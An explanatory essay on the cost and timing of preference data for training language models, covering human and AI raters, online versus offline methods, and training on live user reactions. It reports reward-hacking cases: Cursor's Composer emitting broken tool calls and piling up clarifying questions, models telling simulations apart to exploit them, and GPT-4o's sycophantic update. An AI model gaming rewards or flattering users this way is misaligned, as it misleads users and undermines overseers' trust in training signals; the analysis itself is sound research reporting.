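Preparation adds proportionally more time to a short session than to a long one. For the Bowling trainers, practice scoring alone added ten minutes to a 15-minute session. Atari raters played the game for five minutes before making comparisons, which could take five hours.

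Live scoring is also tiring because the observer can't pause. Zhang and colleagues call it "time-consuming and cognitively demanding", and they put breaks between the games. People who compare recordings can stop at any time, but long days are still a problem in careful reading work. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), which isn't about preference data, reports a limit of six hours a day for people looking for contradictions between scientific reviews.

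Teams often pay more than one person to make the same judgment. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges on very long videos, three people compared each of 152 pairs of answers. The work took 87 hours at an average of $8.23 an hour, or about $716 in total ($4.71 per pair). One item in ten was a trivial question to check attention, and the researchers discarded all ratings from anyone who failed one.

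*Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, used 29 professional annotators, who each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. Two annotators judged each item independently, so each item took about 24 minutes of work before any discussion of disagreements or further review.

A second rater can judge a recorded pair of trajectories the next day. A second opinion on a live score requires either another observer in the room or a recording, and a score given from a recording is no longer live.

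### What a comparison costs now

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 of labour at the US minimum wage. A day on a rented machine cost about $25. They concluded that further cuts to the number of comparisons would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost nearly as much as the raters' labour.

That conclusion depended on quick judgments and low pay, and language models have changed both. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found that comparing two long answers based on a source document took an average of 419 seconds, about 100 times as long as comparing a pair of Atari clips.

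Hourly pay is also much higher. On 5 December 2026, the AITraining.jobs page *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. At that rate, a 419-second comparison costs $5.82. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for lawyers. At $400, the same comparison would cost about $47.

These figures are rough because the advertisements cover many kinds of AI training work and pay varies widely. In law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found one platform offering $300 an hour and another offering $24.

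Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the current price of a human preference judgment at around $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. Simpler judgments can cost less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates that each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to five minutes. The annotation still took fewer than 20 people about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week.

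Buying comparisons from a data company adds delays. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and gives about $500,000 as an example price for a smaller one. The buyer and the company use the first batches to settle the instructions, and the buyer often discards much of that data. The buyer has to book experts in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. If the new model isn't ready when the raters are, the buyer may have to collect comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts.

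Waiting may also hurt the raters. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a worker on a project run by the data company Mercor. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. She had been counting on the pay for a deposit on a flat.

Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that labour may now cost more than computing for the largest models. They cite the sales of the data company Scale AI, which were about $870 million in 2024. Those sales include many kinds of data besides comparisons, so they are a poor measure of what preference data alone costs.

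One way to reduce the human time per training pair is to ask annotators for more feedback on answers they have already read. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators also mark the passages they liked or disliked and give reasons, which raised the time per pair of answers by 9%, from 419 to 455 seconds. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one by one, and each rewrite gave another training pair, for an average of 10.4 pairs instead of one. The extra pairs are worth less than separate human comparisons because nobody checked that each rewrite was an improvement, but the model trained on them still did better in human tests than one trained on the plain comparisons.

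### What AI raters change

An AI rater doesn't get tired or wait for clips, and it can judge the current policy's answers as soon as they appear. According to Lambert, one judgment costs less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) calculated that each pair costs 1 to 2 cents, including generating the answers. Nearly all of that paid for the rater, which judged every pair 32 times and took the majority verdict. They estimated that a pair judged by humans costs $1.30 to $1.55, based on what an earlier project had paid its crowdworkers.

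With $1,000, a developer could therefore buy about 770 human pairs or 98,000 AI-labelled ones. Banerjee and colleagues trained three small language models on each kind of data and had another AI judge the results. On helpfulness, most of the gain from AI-labelled data came within the first few hundred dollars, and then the gains levelled off. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, when it beat the best AI-labelled result for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never matched the AI-labelled data.

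The result is useful for someone with a small budget, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rater, because the AI-labelled sets also contained different questions and answers from the human-labelled ones. An AI judge may also favour the kind of answer that another AI rater prefers. The human-labelled sets varied a lot too. One inferred preferences from Reddit votes instead of asking people to compare answers, and training on it made models worse.

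Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisier but less biased than AI judgments. Collecting more judgments averages out noise but doesn't remove bias. If an AI rater always prefers the longer answer, 98,000 of its comparisons will teach that preference more firmly than 770 would. People therefore still need to check the rater, which may be a better use of their time than judging routine pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, human-checked pairs made up only a couple of percent of the final data, and an automatic process selected tens of millions of others.

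Some of the human work has also moved from judging answers to writing the standards for judging them. Workers on the Mercor project wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria, and each task took hours. If one list takes four hours to write at $50 an hour, it costs $200, far more than any single comparison. But an AI rater can apply the list to every new answer the policy gives to that question, so over 1,000 answers the cost of human labor falls to 20 cents per answer.

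## Do language models need fresh comparisons during training?

Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning without collecting new judgments, although an AI rater could judge the answers at every step. They fit a reward model to stored comparisons and freeze it. The language model, which is the policy, then answers a set of prompts (questions or instructions), producing on-policy samples that no rater sees. The frozen reward model scores these answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely.

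With refreshed comparisons, a rater judges the policy's latest answers during training. Direct methods instead train the policy only on stored comparisons, so it doesn't need to generate answers during training.

### Training directly on stored pairs

The best-known direct method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as a way to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning algorithm.

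Let g be the natural logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become since training began. If the rater chose answer A over answer B, DPO's penalty for the pair is

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(g_A-g_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry penalty with βg in place of the reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two values of g, as this example with β = 0.1 shows.

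| Probability of the chosen answer | Probability of the rejected answer | Difference in g | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 | 0.693 |
| Doubles | Halves | 1.39 | 0.626 |
| Halves | Falls to an eighth | 1.39 | 0.626 |

In the last row, both answers have become less likely, so the probability they lost must have gone to other answers, perhaps ones that nobody has compared. The penalty is as low as in the row above, where the policy learned what the rater wanted. A method that never uses the policy's new answers can't distinguish these two cases.

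### Continuous human labelling in 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared training on a fixed set of comparisons with training on comparisons refreshed during the run. Contractors working through Scale AI picked the best of four answers, and contractors also judged the finished models. The policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the refreshed version, labels arrived continuously, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, each time on all the labels collected so far.

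When the model had to continue a story cheerfully or with vivid description, 5,000 labels were enough, and it didn't matter whether people gave them before or during training. Judges preferred the model trained on a fixed set of labels in 50% of cases on the first task and 48% on the second. Fresh labels did help with summaries. With 60,000 labels, judges preferred the model trained on fresh labels for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, although the figure for Reddit in the paper's introduction is 71%.

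These figures are noisy because training runs varied a lot and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat them with human raters. On Reddit posts, a model trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. More labels should not make a model worse, so chance can evidently shift such a result by about ten points. The advantage of refreshed comparisons was only 14 or 15 points.

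The refreshed labels also failed to stop the model from copying whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Judges still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The instructions told contractors to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some contractors mainly checked for copied text because that was quick. Copying did keep most summaries accurate (26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries had no unsupported statements), but the researchers hadn't wanted it. Refreshed comparisons update the reward model on what the policy does, but they also train it on any shortcut the raters take.

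The researchers blamed continuous collection for their failure to notice. Labels had to come back quickly, and by the time quality checks identified a careless contractor, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. But the fixed set came through the same fast system, so the experiment can't show that slower collection would have caught the problem.

Continuous collection also complicated the software. Labelling, reward learning and policy training ran together, so a bug in any of them stopped everything, and the team often had to switch to a fixed set to find the bug. In an early version that asked for scores from 1 to 10, the scores drifted during training as contractors adjusted to the improving policy. Ji and Chen suspected the same kind of shift in their observers.

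Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting comparisons in batches rather than continuously. The developer collects comparisons of the current policy's answers, fits the reward model to them, freezes it, and trains the policy before collecting the next batch. Raters can then work slowly enough for someone to check their judgments.

### New answers without new labels

Fresh comparisons supply both new answers and new labels, so it is hard to know which helps. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested new answers alone in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Their simulated rater, a "golden" model with 11 billion parameters, relabelled four public sets of comparisons and graded the trained policies.

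The offline method trained a policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method first fitted a preference model to the same pairs, then used this frozen model to compare the policy's new answers, so it received no extra judgments from the golden model. Both methods used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed difference between the two g's instead of an ever larger one.

Although both methods learned from the same judgments, the online policies were generally better than the offline ones at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Their peak performance was also higher on all four datasets, though only slightly so on two. The result is more convincing because the researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method.

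Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Train offline on all the labelled answers from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on chatbot conversations |
| The stored answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by a fully trained online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
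| Offline policies are worse at telling good answers from bad | Check how well each policy ranks the stored pairs | Offline policies ranked pairs better but wrote worse answers |
| The penalty on pairs is at fault | Imitate the winning answer of each pair instead | The gap remained, except on chatbot conversations |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

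The first test is the most informative. Training on the saved answers in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, because each pair reaches the policy when the policy would have written those answers itself. The same pairs helped much less after thorough shuffling. Light shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from the latest version of the policy.

The second result may arise because the starting model rarely writes anything like a stronger model's answers, so learning which of two such answers is better may change little in what it writes. The researchers got better results when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model.

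They also observed the problem shown in the last row of the DPO example. The chosen answers in the stored pairs became less likely in every kind of training, and the drop was largest in offline training. This drop need not harm an online policy, because it moves to new answers that the preference model has compared, but an offline policy may move to answers that were never checked.

When the policy imitated winning answers, the shuffled answers worked about as well as online training, so coverage explained more of the gap. Coverage also explained more of it for larger policies on two of three tasks. The order of the data may therefore matter less for today's models, but they are much larger than the ones tested, so the experiment can't confirm this.

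### New labels from an AI rater

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also refreshed the labels. At each step, the policy wrote two answers to a prompt, a larger language model, PaLM 2-L, chose the better one, and DPO updated the policy. They trained another policy with ordinary DPO on stored human judgments, and people compared the best policy from each method.

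| Task | Preferred refreshed AI labels | Tie | Preferred stored human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpful answers | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmless answers | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

On the summaries, the policy trained with stored labels got worse after about 3,500 training steps, while the one trained with refreshed labels kept improving. The refreshed labels also led to longer answers, which judges often favour, but people still rated these answers higher than others of similar length.

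The margins are wide, but the rater changed along with the timing. When Guo and colleagues used smaller AI raters for the summaries, the advantage disappeared. With the smallest rater, which was the same size as the policy, the model trained on fresh labels beat the one trained on stored human labels only 35.8% of the time, as judged by another AI, Gemini Pro. The win rate was 46.7% with a medium-sized rater and 82.1% with PaLM 2-L. When people scored the answers from 1 to 5, the model with the smallest rater scored 3.41, close to the 3.46 for the model with stored labels. So a developer with good stored labels may get worse results by replacing them with fresh labels from a weak rater.

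Another test comes closer to isolating the value of new labels. The researchers took a reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's preferences between stored answers and used it in place of PaLM 2-L to choose between the policy's new answers. With Gemini Pro again as the judge, the resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons against the policy trained with PaLM 2-L's direct judgments. The old labels probably caused part of this loss, but a reward model also copies the rater imperfectly, even on familiar answers.

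People could hardly have supplied the labels in these experiments. The policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, which used 256,000 samples. At one minute per comparison, the labelling would take one person nearly 4,300 hours. An AI rater also lets the developer change the goal by editing an instruction. When Guo and colleagues told PaLM 2-L to favour very short answers, the policy's average answer fell from about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 40. Quality scores from human raters also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26, but stayed just above the starting model's 3.19.

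AI raters can give scores instead of comparisons. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI's scores agreed with human judgments more than its comparisons did. Training on fresh AI scores also gave better results than Guo and colleagues' method when an AI judged the results. Researchers usually ask people for comparisons because people find it hard to score consistently, but that reason may not apply to an AI rater.

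### Ten thousand fresh pairs or a hundred thousand stored ones

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LIONs*, measured how many stored comparisons one fresh batch could replace. They started with a two-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO on 10,000 stored pairs, some labelled by people and the rest by versions of GPT-4. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and an AI judge called Pair-RM picked the best and the worst. They then trained the model on these new pairs with another round of DPO.

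The score in the table is the percentage of wins against answers by GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before any comparisons | 8.8 |
| 10,000 stored pairs | 12.7 |
| 100,000 stored pairs | 14.9 |
| 10,000 stored pairs, then 5,000 fresh pairs | 13.4 |
| 10,000 stored pairs, then 10,000 fresh pairs | 14.6 |

Training on a total of 20,000 pairs thus worked nearly as well as training on 100,000 stored ones. The saving in human time would be proportionally smaller, because picking the best and worst of five answers takes longer than comparing two. Different judges also compared the stored and fresh pairs, so the timing may not explain the whole gain.

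Fresh pairs did not improve scores on a set of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge tests, while 100,000 stored pairs improved them slightly. *LIONs* notes that a policy is unlikely to learn new facts or skills from its own answers. A fixed set has an advantage here because it may contain answers by stronger models.

### How Google DeepMind's online algorithm works

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report the largest saving so far. Their policy was a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, and their rater was simulated. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored each pair of answers, and the simulator picked one at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

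The offline baseline was the usual arrangement. It collected every comparison on the starting model's answers, fitted a reward model, and trained the policy on that frozen model's judgments. The online algorithm instead updates both models after every 64 comparisons:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the rater compares two answers per prompt.
2. The reward model takes a small step towards the rater's choices, starting from its current state.
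3. The policy learns from the two answers that the rater compared and from the two that the reward model scores highest and lowest.
4. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 new prompts and learns from two pairs per prompt, which the reward model alone selects and judges.

In each round, the policy learns from about 256 pairs, of which the rater has judged only 64. The reward model applies what it learns from each human judgment to many more answers. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy without a reward model, they beat the offline baseline but did clearly worse than with the full algorithm. Guo and colleagues' online DPO beat methods with a reward model, but their AI rater could label as many answers as the policy wrote. The reward model's ability to reuse labels matters more when labels are scarce.

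### The affirmative nudge

For each pair, the reward model estimates the probability p that the rater would choose a given answer. The strength of the policy's update for that answer is

$$s = p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

A positive s makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The small positive number ε is the "affirmative nudge". The paper doesn't give its value, but if ε were 0.02 and p were 0.7 for the better answer, the updates would be +0.22 for the better answer and −0.18 for the worse one, instead of +0.20 and −0.20.

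Without the nudge, the policy improves for a while and then its performance collapses, which the researchers call "tanking". They describe this as common in earlier online algorithms. Going back to a version from before the collapse and delaying the collapse with smaller updates both led to worse results than adding the nudge. The algorithm already penalized moving away from a running average of recent policies, so that penalty evidently wasn't enough.

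Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge works, but the formula suggests a reason. Without ε, the updates for the two answers are equal and opposite, so they affect only the ratio between the answers' probabilities. As with DPO, both probabilities can then fall while the ratio improves, and over many updates the policy may drift towards text it never sampled. The nudge adds a small upward push to both probabilities, which could counter this drift.

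This push would average out to zero if the answers were an exact sample of what the policy might write, because answers that appear more often would gain only as much as they lose to others. But the algorithm draws each token from the five most likely candidates, so the push moves probability towards those five and away from the thousands of other tokens, which are more likely to produce nonsense. If this explanation is right, the push should matter less when the policy samples from all tokens, which is testable.

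### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

In the simpler online version, the rater compares two of the 16 answers, chosen at random. The full algorithm adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each with its own estimate of p, and picks the pair for which these estimates have the highest variance. Christiano and colleagues also picked the pairs with the most disagreement, using three networks.

A pair whose outcome is hard to predict is not always worth asking the rater about. If all 100 networks estimate p at 0.5, the variance is zero and the rater's answer would reveal little, because every network predicts that either choice is equally likely. If half of the networks estimate 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.16, and one answer would indicate which half is wrong.

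One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a rater's choice between them would give information about the right answer.

An ensemble of 100 networks measures uncertainty more finely than an ensemble of three. The extra networks add little computation because they share the main model's processing of the text, and together they add well under 5% to the number of parameters. Each also includes a small, fixed random network, which makes the 100 estimates differ until training on comparisons brings them closer together.

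### Twenty thousand labels, and a billion

The full algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline baseline trained on 200,000. If people provided the labels and each label took 419 seconds, as in the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, this would reduce the work from about 23,300 hours to 2,300. At $50 an hour, it would save more than a million dollars.

The paper also contains a much larger number, a 1,000-fold gain, but this is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the starting model,

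$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. Extending the curves, they predict that their algorithm with a million comparisons would match the offline baseline with a billion. A billion is 5,000 times as many as the baseline ever received.

The prediction is very sensitive to b. A tenfold gain at 20,000 comparisons grows to a 1,000-fold gain at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for the baseline. If the true ratio were 1.5, the gain at a million would be about 70-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every contest, but either could level off at a lower win rate.

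The tenfold gain was measured only with this simulated rater, which also graded the finished policies. A high win rate therefore means the policy learned what the simulator prefers, including any preferences real people don't share. The simulator also has a single, stable reward function. Choosing which questions to ask didn't help with the real raters in Zhou and Biyik's test, so that part of the gain is the least certain to carry over to people.

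Human raters would also have to keep pace with the algorithm. If 64 people each judged one comparison per round and took 419 seconds to do it, 20,000 comparisons would need 313 rounds and more than 36 hours, not counting the time to generate responses and update the models. Every round would have to wait for the slowest person, and there would be little time to check anyone's work. Ziegler and colleagues had this difficulty with continuous labelling in 2019.

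### What changed besides the timing

Many of these experiments changed more than the age of the comparisons.

| Study | Who judged the stored pairs | Who judged the new answers | Who graded the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Contractors | Contractors | Contractors |
| Tang and colleagues | Simulated rater | A model fitted to the stored pairs | The same simulated rater |
| Guo and colleagues | People | PaLM 2-L | People, and Gemini Pro in some tests |
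| Yu and colleagues, *LIONs* | People and GPT-4 models | Pair-RM | GPT-4o |
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulated rater | The same simulated rater | The same simulated rater |

Only the 2019 experiment and DeepMind's used the same rater for stored and new comparisons. Both favour new comparisons, though the 2019 results, which came from human raters, were noisy. DeepMind's experiment found a larger gain but used no human raters. The other three support the weaker conclusion that training on the policy's own answers helps when a good enough judge is available. Models still commonly stand in for people, even for more demanding kinds of feedback. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.5 plays the expert who writes detailed comments on plans for alignment research.

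### When stored pairs are enough

The story-writing tasks of 2019 are the clearest case in which fresh human labels added nothing. Changing a model's tone is a smaller change than teaching it to summarise. The starting model could already write a cheerful sentence now and then, so comparisons of that model's text probably covered most of what the trained model would write.

Theory also supports direct training on stored pairs, within limits. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse DPO, IPO and related methods together. They bound the KL divergence between the trained policy and a benchmark policy by

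$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\delta}{c}} + \frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\delta}{c}$$

Here δ is how far the policy's average penalty exceeds the benchmark's, C measures coverage (a higher value again means poorer coverage), c measures how sharply the penalty curves around its lowest point, and R limits the range of the log-probability ratios. Because e^R grows so fast, the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting a number.

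The shape of the penalty can partly make up for a lack of data. DPO's penalty flattens out as the gap between two answers grows, so policies with very different gaps can have almost the same penalty. IPO's penalty is the squared distance from a target gap, so its curvature is the same everywhere. In a small summarisation experiment, IPO did better than DPO, as the theory predicts.

But Agarwal and colleagues chose a weaker benchmark than the best policy online training could find, because earlier work had shown that direct methods can't reach that policy in general. Developers can use their result to get the most from stored pairs, but it doesn't imply that stored pairs match fresh ones. Tang and colleagues used IPO for both their online and offline methods, and the offline one still fell behind.

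### Collecting in batches

Collecting comparisons in batches gives much of the benefit of fresh comparisons without continuous labelling. Asghari and colleagues tested a version that collected 25,600 comparisons at a time, then retrained both models from their starting points on all the comparisons collected so far. This takes about eight batches for 200,000 comparisons. The batched version did much better than the offline baseline, though not as well as the full online algorithm. Smaller batches improve results further, but each batch requires another complete training run.

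Tang and colleagues found that light shuffling did no harm, so a policy can evidently learn from answers that are slightly out of date. In *LIONs*, a model with eight billion parameters that had already trained extensively on stored pairs improved from 19.1 to 22.0 on a chat test after one batch of 60,000 fresh, AI-labelled pairs.

When the raters are human, batches also fit the way companies buy data. A contract with six weekly deliveries could supply comparisons of six successive policies, provided each new policy is ready when the raters are. The breaks give the developer time to remove careless raters' answers and to read what the policy has started to write. Serious errors can otherwise go unnoticed. During one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The contractors had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write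 nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

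## What happens when users' live reactions become the reward?

People who use a deployed system react to it all day, and the developer doesn't have to pay them. Training on live user feedback turns these reactions into rewards and updates the model within hours. Like a trainer's real-time scores, the reactions refer to something the current policy has just done. But users react for their own purposes, whereas a trainer presses "+1" to teach the agent. A programmer, for example, accepts a suggested line of code because they want to use it.

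The developer therefore has to infer approval from indirect signs, such as whether an edit stays in the code or whether the next message sounds annoyed. These signs can mislead. For example, a programmer may delete a good edit because the plan has changed. Explicit reactions are rare and come at particular moments. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to about 0.1% of its messages, often to end a conversation on a friendly note.

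The agent can also influence the reaction without doing the job better. If the search robot announces that it has looked under the sofa, the owner may be pleased whether or not it has. A trainer who watches every step would notice a false claim, but most users see only the result or the agent's account of it.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a code editor, and Composer is its model for larger programming tasks. A user describes a change, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a second training stage with real users, because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer.

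Each round starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Software in the editor records what users do after each response, and Cursor converts these records into rewards. It then updates the model's weights and tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. A round takes about five hours, so users may use several versions in one day.

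Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error or numbers of users. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewards, since part of the reward comes from Composer's edits. The results therefore show that the loop can change the behaviour it targets, but they are weaker evidence that the code itself got better.

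### Why the reactions have to be fresh

Cursor had already used this method for Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of

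$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion thus raises the expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Training uses the same kind of update as COACH, with the user's reaction in place of the trainer's score. The update reliably raises the average reward only if the suggestions came from the current policy. After one update, the recorded reactions are to the previous policy's suggestions, so Cursor has to deploy the new policy to users to get valid data. For Tab, this took 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

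Training on reactions to an older version of a model can push its behaviour in the wrong direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant asks a clarifying question in 5% of its responses, nearly always because the request is ambiguous, and that asking earns 0.3 more reward than making an edit immediately. Training therefore makes questions more common. At 20%, most of them are unnecessary, and asking earns 0.1 less than an edit. Further training on reactions to the first version would still increase the rate, while training on reactions to the new version would reduce it. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about Composer, and add that the rewards are so noisy that each update needs a large batch even when the data are fresh.

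Neither of Cursor's accounts includes a test against stale reactions. The closest controlled evidence is an A/B test in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how Meta developed its chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Two models started from the same version and were trained with reinforcement learning, one on conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier ones. The first raised engagement per active user by 10.6% more than the second, and the share of users who engaged by 1.6% more. However, a reward model scored new answers from both models, so the test shows the value of fresh conversations rather than fresh reactions.

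The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

Fresh reactions may become harder to get, though each will refer to a finished piece of work. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of an edit, but Cursor expects agents to work alone for longer and ask for input only every few hours or less often.

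### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer must issue a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format, to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded every training example with an invalid call, so a broken call never led to a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Composer could learn to make broken calls without planning to, although Jackson and colleagues call them deliberate. Suppose it fails at a certain kind of task eight times out of ten when it uses valid calls. The eight failures make valid calls less likely on such tasks, and the two successes only partly reverse this. Broken calls cause no update. Since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, some of the probability that valid calls lose goes to broken ones. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative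 examples.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, which Jackson and colleagues don't describe, the incentive to ask never reversed, however many questions Composer asked. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

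The simplified Tab reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which is useful there because it keeps poor suggestions off the screen. But the model's behavior is sensitive to the size of the penalty. If the penalty for a rejected suggestion were 3 points instead of 0.25, the model would gain from showing a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance was above 80%, so it would show nothing most of the time.

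In Meta's chatbots, thumbs-up data had the opposite effect. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. A model that predicts thumbs-ups therefore scores a long answer higher than a clarifying question. Users may well want about the same number of questions from both products, but one product's reward produced too many and the other's would have produced too few.

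### Do real users expose reward hacking sooner?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because Cursor can make errors when it collects the data, converts them into signals or computes the reward. But they argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want to get something done and will object, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

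Part of this argument is convincing, because a trick that depends on a flaw in a simulated environment earns no reward from a real user. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, reports that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then tries tricks that raise its reward in the simulation.

Meta's experience also shows that live tests can reveal that a reward model has been hacked. When the team compared the twelfth version of its chatbot with the previous one, a reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's answers higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in the A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats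 a win rate above 65% as a warning.

This worked because Meta measured something other than the reward. If the reward itself comes from users' reactions, a flaw that users don't notice affects neither the reward nor the test. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that training a video recommender on users' reactions raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training on a reward model. It argues that direct reactions reduce reward hacking because they reflect real preferences, but watch time would also rise if the system kept people watching videos they later regretted.

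Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. Reward hacking violates that condition. In the clarifying-questions case, Cursor discovered the problem by monitoring the edit rate, and users' reactions were part of the data that had produced the problem.

Programming is a favourable case for Cursor's argument because users soon get annoyed when the code they asked for doesn't run. But a security flaw may go unnoticed for months, until long after the reward for the edit has entered the training data. Users are even less likely to object to an error they enjoy.

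### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April OpenAI responded by changing the model's system prompt, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

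OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so this explanation is its judgment after the event.

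Before release, the automatic tests were positive, but none measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

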